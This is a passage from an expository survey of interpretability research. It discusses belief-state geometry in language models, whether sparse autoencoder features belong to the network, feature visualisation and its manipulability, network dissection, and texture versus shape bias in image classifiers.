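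In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a pretrained language model, Llama 3.2 with a billion weights, but gave it an artificial input, a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so its output probabilities form a distribution over numbers. After about 100 numbers, this distribution closely matched the one that generated the list.

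The activations for different means, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, formed a smooth curve. Those for different standard deviations, with the mean fixed at 500, formed another curve roughly perpendicular to the first. The researchers tried to predict the position for a new mean and standard deviation by adding the shifts along the two curves, but the prediction missed the true position. This is evidence against treating the activations as a sum of two separate shapes, one for each quantity.

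"Belief" has a looser meaning here than in the three-state experiment. A point on these curves represents an estimate of the mean and standard deviation, whereas an ideal observer would hold probabilities over all possible means. After 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, the mean is uncertain by about 10, and after 1,000 by about 3. The study mapped the estimates but not this uncertainty. The output distributions form curves of the same shape, so the activations may encode only the upcoming output.

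The curves matter for steering. To move the model's output from a mean of 300 to one of 500, Sarfati and colleagues first added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The output mean rose, but the distribution became much too wide, because the straight path cuts across the bend through points that don't correspond to any normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. Following the curve moved the mean and kept the width close to its original value.

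Softmax does not force this bend. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the logit of the number x is

μx/s² − x²/(2s²)

plus a constant that is the same for every x. With s fixed, the logits move in a straight line as μ changes, so averaging the exact logits for 300 and 700 gives those for 500 with the same width. The straight path must fail for another reason, possibly the final normalisation, or logits that are inaccurate far from the mean.

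An independent reproduction recovered the curves and the contrast between the two ways of steering. Even with the original code, it could not match one set of figures for how well probes for neighbouring means predict the probe for a mean between them. It also found that an apparent drop in the number of dimensions needed to read the mean at the last layer depended on how the probes were trained.

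### Which Bayesian observer?

Sarfati and colleagues also changed the distribution halfway through a list, raising the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. An observer who assumes that all the numbers come from one distribution would in effect average them, and after 100 new numbers would expect a mean of (1,000 · 300 + 100 · 700)/1,100 ≈ 336. Llama's output moved to the new mean much faster. The width of its output distribution grew at first and took about 300 numbers to settle again.

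Llama therefore does not behave like that observer. But an observer who expects occasional changes would also discard old evidence quickly, as the observer of the two-state machine does at every step. When the list switched back and forth many times, Llama adapted faster at the later switches, as expected of an observer learning that switches happen. Calling a model Bayesian means little without specifying which hypotheses it considers and their initial probabilities.

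One test avoids this problem when the order of the data carries no information. Whatever a Bayesian observer's initial beliefs, its next prediction must on average equal its current one. For example, suppose a coin has a fixed probability of showing 0, equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.3. The observer predicts a 0 with probability 0.55. This rises to 0.664 after a 0 and falls to 0.411 after a 1, so the average next prediction is 0.55 · 0.664 + 0.45 · 0.411, which is again 0.55. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. Predictions that drift in a foreseeable direction cannot come from any Bayesian observer of such a coin. Falck, Wang and Holmes used this property in 2024 to test whether *in-context learning*, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, is Bayesian.

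Experiments with unfamiliar tasks show that one network can work in two ways. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of rolls from a fixed collection of loaded dice, and on similar tasks. They describe the activation vector as

h ≈ average + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + … + (a vector for the current token)

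Here θₖ is a fixed vector for die k, and the weights β are positive and add up to 1. On sequences from familiar dice, the weights stayed close to the probabilities Bayes' rule gives each die. In the coin example, a single 0 would place the activation vector 72.7% of the way from one coin's vector to the other's.

An observer who considered only the familiar dice would assume a new die was one of them, and after enough rolls would become certain it was the closest match. Transformers trained on enough different tasks could often do better by following the frequencies in the sequence itself. They encoded these frequencies in directions nearly perpendicular to those for the familiar dice, so a probe for beliefs about the training tasks would largely miss them. One could still call this behaviour Bayesian by letting the observer consider more dice, but the same network would then need different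 initial beliefs for familiar and unfamiliar sequences.

Yan and colleagues also found a task on which the description fails altogether. They hid a long string of balanced brackets at random places among other symbols, so that no short summary of the sequence is enough to predict what comes next. The activations did not settle on a fixed vector for each string, although they had settled on one for each die. The evidence from pretrained models is more favourable. As a prompt gave more signs of a particular persona, the weights in one instruction-tuned model shifted much as Bayesian probabilities would. But ordinary text also has nested clauses and distant references, and nobody has yet compared a model's activations with the correct beliefs about those.

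## Whether the patterns found belong to the network or to the method

When a hidden Markov model generates the text, researchers can calculate the probabilities that a network should assign to the hidden states and check whether the network's activations contain them. For pretrained language models, they have no known correct answer to check against, and the kind of pattern they find depends on the method. Using different methods, researchers have described Llama 3.1 8B in terms of directions, Gaussian clouds and curves. A method that can only return directions will return them from any network, so finding them is weak evidence that they belong to the network.

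The patterns can also come from the data. Suppose a network paints pictures of fruit, and its later layers use only three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries in a large learned dictionary, might learn one entry for lemons, one for limes and one for tomatoes, because those colours are common in the pictures. Each entry would have a clear meaning, but the later layers would not use these categories.

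Most of the evidence in this dispute concerns SAEs. It shows that the usual scores are not enough to establish that a dictionary entry belongs to the network. It also shows that a dictionary is one of several workable descriptions, but not that its entries are arbitrary.

### What each type of autoencoder can find

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out which arrangements of concepts each type of SAE can detect. An SAE computes a list of scores v, one for each dictionary entry, and then replaces it with the nearest list in a permitted set S:

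g(v) = the π in S with the smallest ‖π − v‖²

In the standard ReLU type, S contains every list without negative numbers. In the TopK type, a list in S must also have at most k entries above zero. ReLU turns scores of 3, −1 and 2 into 3, 0 and 2, while TopK with k = 1 turns them into 3, 0 and 0. A third type, JumpReLU, sets every score below a learned threshold to zero.

The choice of S determines where in activation space an entry can be active. A ReLU or JumpReLU entry is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can be specific to a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK entry is active only if its score is among the k highest. Apart from the constant terms, doubling the activation vector doubles every score and leaves the same entries active, so TopK separates concepts by angle.

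If three concepts lie at (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), the middle one is on the line between the other two. Any half of the plane that contains it therefore also contains one of its neighbours, so no ReLU entry can be active for it alone. A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 and entries at 0°, 45° and 90° separates all three. At the middle point the scores are 0.5, 0.71 and 0.5, so only the second entry is active. But TopK would not separate concepts at (1, 0) and (3, 0), which differ only in strength. It also uses k entries for every input, whether a concept needs one dimension or five, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU can vary the number.

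Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data and on the activations of real models. SAEs missed concepts that violated their assumptions. A new SAE design called SpaDE, which allows for curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, found some of the concepts that the others missed. A network may therefore represent a concept that is absent from an SAE's dictionary. Other tests are needed to check whether the entries an SAE returns are features of the network.

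### Planted features

One such test is to apply the method to artificial data whose true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features. They made each artificial activation vector by adding about 20 of these at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 entries, of which about 20 could be active at once, to match the number of true features and the number used in each vector.

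When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types recovered almost none. BatchTopK, which picks the highest scores across a whole batch of inputs instead of for each input, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The three types that recovered almost no features still explained about 67% of the variation in the activation vectors, which researchers would normally consider a fairly good result.

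Features in real networks probably differ greatly in frequency. In a second version, the rarest features occurred about once in 300,000 inputs and the most common about once in 16. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. The share of variation explained therefore does not measure how many features an autoencoder recovers.

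The low percentages understate how much feature activity was captured, because the autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common features. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. TopK therefore captured nearly everything that was active at any moment, even though it missed most of the features. The rare features that the autoencoders missed can still be important, for example to a researcher looking for a behaviour that a model shows once in 100,000 texts.

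Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only make recovery harder, since real features are correlated. But real activations may be easier in another respect, because active features may interfere with each other less. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by 0.1, so 19 other active features disturb the reading of any one feature by about 0.1 · √19 = 0.44, nearly half its strength. For 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of the language model Gemma 2 2B, the same calculation gives 0.26. The researchers also ran a separate benchmark that includes correlations. With 100 active entries, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest entry was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the other types. Recovery therefore often fails, but not always, and the result depends heavily on the type of autoencoder.

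### Partly random dictionaries

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues instead tested how well an autoencoder scores when its training is restricted. They trained SAEs with 73,728 entries on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, along with three restricted versions. The first had random directions that training could not change. The second had random directions that training could adjust, as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the third, the weights that determine which inputs activate each entry stayed random, and training could change only the thresholds and directions.

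The table shows the results for BatchTopK with 160 active entries. In the probing test, researchers choose the one entry that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measure its accuracy. Guessing scores 0.5. In the editing test, they replace some of the entry strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at changing one fact and success at preserving the others.

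| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Activating weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also measured how easily a language model could describe the entries. GPT-4o-mini described each entry from texts that activated it, and a second copy used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the entry. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one with nearly random directions. With random activating weights, only about 30% of the entries scored above 0.7.

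The paper's summary overstates the baselines' performance by concluding that they match trained SAEs. It uses the best baseline for each test, so the probing score of 0.69 and the editing score of 0.73 come from two different autoencoders. Across three layers of two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, even with only three training runs each.

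The editing test was also uninformative in two of the three layers. The fully trained autoencoders scored barely better there than no edit, so the baselines could not fall far behind. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because it changes none of the target facts and preserves all the others. The trained autoencoders scored 0.51 in a later layer of Gemma and 0.53 in Llama 3 8B. One baseline in Llama explained none of the variation and performed at chance in the probing test, yet it scored 0.485 for editing.

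The most successful baseline is also less random than its name, "soft-frozen", suggests. A direction d of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point r has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. Training can choose u freely. If u points along a real feature, d has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these directions have practically no chance of aligning closely with a given feature. That is correct, but a partial match may be enough for the tests. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves a learned part of only 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

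These small drops support the paper's narrower conclusion that an autoencoder can get respectable scores without learning directions that closely match features, so the scores don't prove that it has learned them. Dictionary size is part of the reason, since a few of the tens of thousands of entries will track any common topic by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and explicitly not as a verdict against SAEs.

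### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the network instead of the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automated scores for how easily the entries can be described did not distinguish these SAEs from those trained on real language models.

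This can happen because even an untrained transformer gives each token its own starting vector, and random layers do not erase all the differences between tokens. An SAE can then learn an entry that is active only on the word "man". The description "the word *man*" predicts the entry's activity perfectly, so the entry gets a high score even though the network has learned nothing about men or English. The score measures how well a description predicts an entry's activity, not how simple the pattern is.

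Untrained networks are a good control because comparing them with trained networks separates structure in the data from structure that training adds. Some findings have held up in this comparison, including the extra region boundaries between classes of images and the compact representation of five processes at once, but untrained networks can also score high for interpretability.

### Different seeds and different sizes

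If an SAE found the network's own features, a second SAE trained on the same network should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. In an SAE with 131,000 entries for one MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found similar disagreement in three language models, at several layers and with two sets of training text.

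An overlap of 30% is still far more than unrelated sets of directions would have in a space with thousands of dimensions, so something in the activations leads different runs to some of the same directions. But an entry found by training a single SAE might well be missing from another run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

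TopK was less stable across seeds than the standard ReLU type, even when the two had the same number of active entries. Yet TopK recovered planted features best. If real activations were sums of independent, equally common directions, as in the easiest planted test, TopK would find nearly all of them in every run, so the results would be similar across seeds. Its instability suggests that real activations have a different structure, which is a problem for the simplest version of the linear view as well as for SAEs.

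The size of the dictionary also affects what it contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that do not break down any further. To test for completeness, they transferred entries from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a technique called *stitching*, and found that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. To test whether entries break down further, they trained *meta-SAEs*, which look for a sparse description of the directions in another SAE's dictionary. Entries from large SAEs were often combinations of entries from smaller ones.

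The sparsity penalty explains why a large dictionary would contain combinations. Suppose a layer represents "blue" and "square" along perpendicular directions of length 1. A dictionary with only these two entries needs a strength of 1 for each, or 2 in total, to rebuild the vector for a blue square. A single entry of length 1 that points halfway between them needs a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41. An SAE with spare entries can therefore lower its penalty by adding one for "blue square", even if the network uses only the two parts. The training error does not identify the dictionary size at which this should stop, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size to suit the task.

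### Performance in use

SAEs might still be useful even if their entries are not canonical, but early practical results were discouraging. In a March 2025 report cited by Korznikov and colleagues, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced negative results on practical tasks and gave SAE research a lower priority. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including types of prompt absent from the training examples, and ordinary linear probes did better than SAEs.

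Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran a broader comparison on two sizes of Gemma 2, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. One task was to detect whether a text contained a concept. The other was to steer the model so that its answers included the concept. A language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The score was the harmonic mean of the three:

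3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well by forcing the concept into gibberish.

Prompting the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse on both tasks than *difference-in-means*, a simple method that subtracts the average activation vector for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

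The SAEs' loss to prompting is weak evidence about whether their entries belong to the network, because a prompt acts through every layer and developers train these models to follow instructions. Difference-in-means also produces a single direction in the same layer, so the SAEs' loss to that method is more relevant. For many concepts, there was evidently a better direction than the one researchers got from the SAE.

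The labels may be partly at fault. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from existing labels for the SAE's own entries, so every concept had an entry that supposedly stood for it. But a language model wrote those labels from texts that activate each entry, and some were probably wrong. Difference-in-means learned each concept from 144 labelled examples, half with the concept and half without.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced these labels with tags, such as "baseball", that users had added to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each entry and tag, they checked how well the entry's activity in a post predicted the tag. They discarded rare tags and entries with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each entry. SAEs then came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA,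 a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, but did worse than prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen call this a partial rebuttal, which is fair. They tested the concepts that had a well-matched entry in the SAE, so their result shows that some entries are good for steering. It doesn't show that a researcher who starts with a concept will find such an entry. The method also needs tagged data, although a main attraction of SAEs is that they work without it.

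Another of their findings is more directly relevant to the dispute. When they chose entries only by which posts activated them, amplifying those entries still tended to produce text about the tag. If an entry activates on text about baseball and amplifying it makes the model write about baseball, it is hard to dismiss as a pattern in the data alone. Repeating the test on partly random dictionaries would show how much of this success depends on learned directions.

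### One shape, many tilings

Bhalla and colleagues offer a defence against the objection that different seeds produce different entries. If a concept lies on a curved shape, different sets of entries can cover it equally well, so two runs may describe the same shape in different ways.

Suppose one run covers the circle of weekdays with entries at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another run uses 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest entries from the two runs are 60° apart and have a cosine of 0.5, so comparing entries individually would probably find no match. But all six entries lie in the same plane, and either set of three can rebuild every point on the circle without negative strengths.

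Bhalla and colleagues propose this explanation without testing it across seeds. A test would have to compare groups of entries. Researchers could find the entries that cover days of the week in each run, then measure how much of each entry from one run lies in the space spanned by the other run's group. If the tiling account is right, nearly all of it should. Almost none of an unrelated direction would lie in that space. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, a random unit vector's projection onto a given plane typically has length √(2/4096) ≈ 0.02. The groups would have to be small, because a few thousand entries can span the whole space, which contains every direction.

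The defence would fail if the groups from different runs spanned different spaces. It would also be weakened if runs disagreed as much about isolated concepts, such as a particular surname, as about days, temperatures and colours, since an isolated concept has no curve to divide up. Tiling can't explain the failures with planted features, because Korznikov and colleagues planted separate directions with no curved shapes among them. Most types of SAE still missed over 90% of these directions when their frequencies varied.

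If this defence succeeds and many tilings are equally valid, no single entry in any of them is a unit of the network. The circle would be the pattern that belongs to the network, and researchers who label, steer or remove entries one at a time would be working with pieces that depend on the random seed.

### Agreement between networks

Patterns that recur in separately trained networks are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. Single units provide the cleanest comparison because they are part of the network itself, rather than the product of a second training procedure. Olah and colleagues found units that respond to curves in several image classifiers with different designs. In several classifiers, they also found units that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse detail.

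This agreement cannot come from an SAE, but it could come from the data. Hindupur and colleagues cite work from 1996 in which Olshausen and Field applied sparse coding, the older technique behind SAEs, to natural photographs without using a classifier. This produced detectors for small wave-like patches of light and dark. Photographs are full of edges, so even very different procedures will find them. A pattern can also belong to both the data and the network. For the curve units, the evidence for this is their weights and the later units that use their output.

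Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim in 2024. According to their *Platonic representation hypothesis*, networks trained on different data for different tasks are converging on a shared representation of the world. To compare two networks, they run the same n inputs through both (or, for an image model and a language model, pictures and their captions). For each input i, they find its k nearest neighbours in each network's activation space, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and count how many are the same:

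alignment = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If each input has ten neighbours in each network and three are shared, the alignment is 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that better language models were more closely aligned with image models, but the alignment reached only about 0.16. They left open whether this is high or low.

Suppose two networks arrange 1,000 pictures at random. If we compared the ten nearest neighbours of each picture, the networks' alignment would be about 0.01. Now suppose the pictures fall into ten obvious groups of 100, such as animals, food and buildings. If both networks separated the groups but arranged the pictures within each group at random, their alignment would be about 0.10. A score of 0.16 could therefore reflect mostly broad topics. An untrained network may also place similar pictures close together because their pixels are similar, so a convincing comparison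 has to include untrained networks.

The measure also cannot resolve the dispute about methods, because it depends only on distances, and one set of distances is compatible with many dictionaries. Even if two networks had an alignment of 1, researchers could still describe their shared geometry as directions, clouds or a tiled curve. Convergence would be evidence that the geometry is not an accident of one network, but it would not show which description is right.

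### Why planted features and interventions weigh most

Agreement between seeds has a similar weakness. Two runs of the same SAE rest on the same assumptions, so both could produce the same artefact. In the blue square example, every run with a large enough dictionary might add the combined entry. If two runs produce incompatible lists, at most one can be the complete list of the network's features, but matching lists would not prove that the list is right.

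Planting features avoids this problem because researchers know the answer in advance, but they must decide what to plant. An SAE that recovers independent directions may fail on correlated ones or on circles, so a good result holds only for networks that resemble the test. A bad result applies more widely, because if a method cannot find separate directions in data made of them, researchers need a specific reason to trust it on a language model.

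Interventions, by contrast, have the advantage of using the real network, whose later layers determine the result. If changing an entry changes the output as expected from its label, without other effects, the network responds to something along that entry's direction. But the editing scores for nearly random directions show that a successful edit is not enough evidence on its own. An intervention also needs a comparison with random directions of the same size and number, and a score on which making no change does not count as half right.

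The experiments on belief states come closest to combining the two kinds of evidence. Ehrlich and colleagues built the processes that generated their data, so they could check that overwriting a belief changed the network's outputs much as Bayes' rule predicts. Assumptions that a probe imposed on the activations could not alone produce that result.

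## Whether image models detect what people see

Researchers cannot calculate what an ideal observer would believe about a photograph, because nobody can write down the process that generates photographs. They can, however, compare how a network and a person respond to the same photograph. Many units in image classifiers respond to features people recognise, such as curves, fur and dog heads. But the classifiers of the 2010s based their answers largely on local detail, and partly on patterns too faint for people to see. Newer models rely on much the same cues as people, though they still make different mistakes and group objects differently.

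### Building an image that excites a unit

Much of the evidence that units respond to recognisable things comes from *feature visualisation*. Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image x to raise a unit's activation a:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

The program starts from random noise and runs it through the network. It calculates how *a* would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises *a*, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used 2,560 steps for most of their images of units in InceptionV1.

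To visualise a whole class, they raised its logit rather than its probability, because a class's softmax probability can also rise when the other logits fall. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first class has a probability of 66.5%. Lowering the other two logits by 5 each raises this to 99.7% without adding any evidence for the first class.

Plain optimisation produces fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but doesn't look like a photograph or any recognisable picture. At each step the program therefore shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5% and rotates it by up to 5 degrees, which suppresses patterns that excite the unit only in one exact position. Stronger constraints give more realistic images, but if the constraint is a second network trained on photographs, it becomes unclear which network supplied the details.

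Searching for photographs that excite a unit is simpler than optimising an image, but photographs don't separate what the unit detects from what usually appears with it. Nearly all the farm photographs that excite the cow classifier's grass unit would also contain cows, whereas an optimised image should contain only grass. A single optimised image can also mislead. The image optimised for one InceptionV1 unit looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers optimised several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, but all showed fur. Photographs that excited the unit confirmed this, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

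### From edges to dog heads

Google Research's 2017 post announcing the article *Feature Visualization* describes successive layers that detect edges, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. The early steps have the best support, and *Curve Detectors* reports curve units in every vision model its authors had examined in detail. Olah and colleagues studied the connection between an early curve unit in InceptionV1 and a later one for the same orientation. It is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, and the strong positive weights lie along a curve. The later unit therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve that line up into a longer one.

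Olah and colleagues describe a unit that detects dog heads seen from any angle and receives input from units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The evidence for this unit is weaker than for the curve units, because artificial dog heads are much harder to draw and the weights are much harder to set by hand. They also point out that people often lack the words to distinguish an object detector from a detector for a texture that is highly correlated with the object. For example, a unit that responds to dog fur will do well on most tests for dogs.

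### Scoring units against labelled pictures

Inspecting units one at a time invites wishful thinking, so Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the comparison with human concepts. They assembled pictures in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures. The positions above the threshold form the unit's region M, and the pixels with a concept's label form the region L. The score is their intersection over union:

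IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

If each region has 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150 = 0.33. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this threshold is surprisingly low and that even the best examples reach only about 0.30. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. The scores are low partly because of the method, though. If a concept covers 1% of all pixels, a unit that is active at 0.5% of positions, all inside the concept, scores only 0.5. A unit active at a random 0.5% of positions scores about 0.003, so a score of 0.04 is around twelve times better than chance. But a unit with that score still mostly responds to something else or misses most of the concept.

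Bau and colleagues also ran a control that doesn't depend on where the threshold lies. They randomly rotated the activation space of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the units. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This contradicts the 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that random mixtures are as easy to interpret as units. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report that, in their experience, random directions often seemed meaningful, but less often than units did.

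For units in that last layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because the collection had few suitable names for simple patterns.

The concepts also depended on the training task. Networks trained to recognise places had more object detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because places such as kitchens and streets contain many objects. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no units for colour. But a match with a concept shows at most that a unit is selective for that concept, and the scores don't measure whether the network's answers depend on the unit.

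### Images that can show anything

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, set out to deceive feature visualisation. They took a unit F in InceptionV1 that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They also trained a small classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that occur during optimisation. Then they wired up a new unit:

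A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

Here k is a large constant. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During optimisation, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The unit responds to feathers in every photograph, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. With a fixed pattern in place of D, the visualisation can show anything, including the Mona Lisa. Replacing every visualisation in the last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same image, with no change in accuracy.

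Ordinary networks have no such circuit, so the researchers also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They compared the activations produced by visualisations of a class, such as cats, with those produced by photographs of that class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The network evidently processes an image that excites the "cat" output differently from a photograph of a cat.

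They also proved that we can infer little about a unit's behaviour from its highest and lowest points alone. For example, suppose two units both depend on the amount of fur x in a picture, from 0 to 1, and one computes x while the other computes x¹⁰. They have the same maximum and minimum, but at x = 0.8 their activations are 0.80 and 0.11. For any neural network unit, there is another with the same extremes and very different behaviour elsewhere, so no method of interpreting the extremes can be reliable for both.

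The proof assumes that a researcher has only the extreme images, and the similarity test covered only units in the last layer. Neither undermines the findings about curve units, which Olah and colleagues also studied using photographs, drawn curves and the weights. But for many other units, the evidence is an optimised image and a few photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

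### A cat with an elephant's skin

InceptionV1 contains units for curves, dog heads and wheels, but its answers may depend on something else. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using pictures in which shape and texture conflict. CNNs are convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small grids of weights at every position in an image. The researchers made 1,280 images in 16 categories with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface of another. One image had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. All four networks in the test classified the original pictures correctly.

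People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing, and then chose a category. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50's top answer for the cat was "Indian elephant".

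How much a network relied on shape depended heavily on its training data. The researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time. Networks had not needed shape to classify the standard photographs. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no way to relate distant patches to each other, had the right answer among its top five for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 10% of the repainted ones.

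### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) identified several problems with this test. The borrowed textures also carried colours and pieces of outline. Style transfer spread them over the background as well as the object, so texture covered more area than shape. People answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have biased them towards shape. A forced choice also measures only which cue determines the answer when the two conflict, and a network might still depend heavily on the other cue.

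They therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted local shapes such as ears and wheels. A smoothing filter weakened texture, and conversion to grey removed colour. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written names. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

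| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
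| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The first four networks are CNNs and the last three are transformers. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, came closest to people on nearly every cue.

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. Their comparison between cues is weaker than it looks because the treatments had different strengths. By their own measures, the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture. Accuracy would therefore be expected to drop more after shuffling even if a network used both cues equally. A better argument for their conclusion is that the basic ResNet50 kept only 28% of its accuracy after shuffling, even though the texture within the pieces was intact. Texture alone was evidently not enough for it, although the new edges between the pieces may also have lowered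 its accuracy.

The dispute is partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues treat a picture packed with bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues treat the contour of a bottle's neck as local shape. A network that responds to bottle necks wherever they occur would therefore count as texture-biased in the first study and shape-reliant in the second. Both experiments found that older classifiers, unlike people, relied on small details and made little use of how those details fit together.

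Comparing rows is safer than comparing columns, because every row was tested on the same pictures. The two ResNet50 rows have the same architecture, and changing only the training raised accuracy after the 6-by-6 shuffle from 28% to 62%. The plain vision transformer (ViT) scored only slightly higher on the same shuffle, at 64%. Some of the gain from modern training may be superficial, because that training often includes pictures with missing patches, which resemble shuffled pictures.

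The right cue also depends on the task. In the same study, networks trained on medical images generally relied more on colour, while those trained on aerial photographs relied more on texture. Fields and housing estates have no characteristic outline, so a network should use texture to recognise them.

### Patterns that people cannot see

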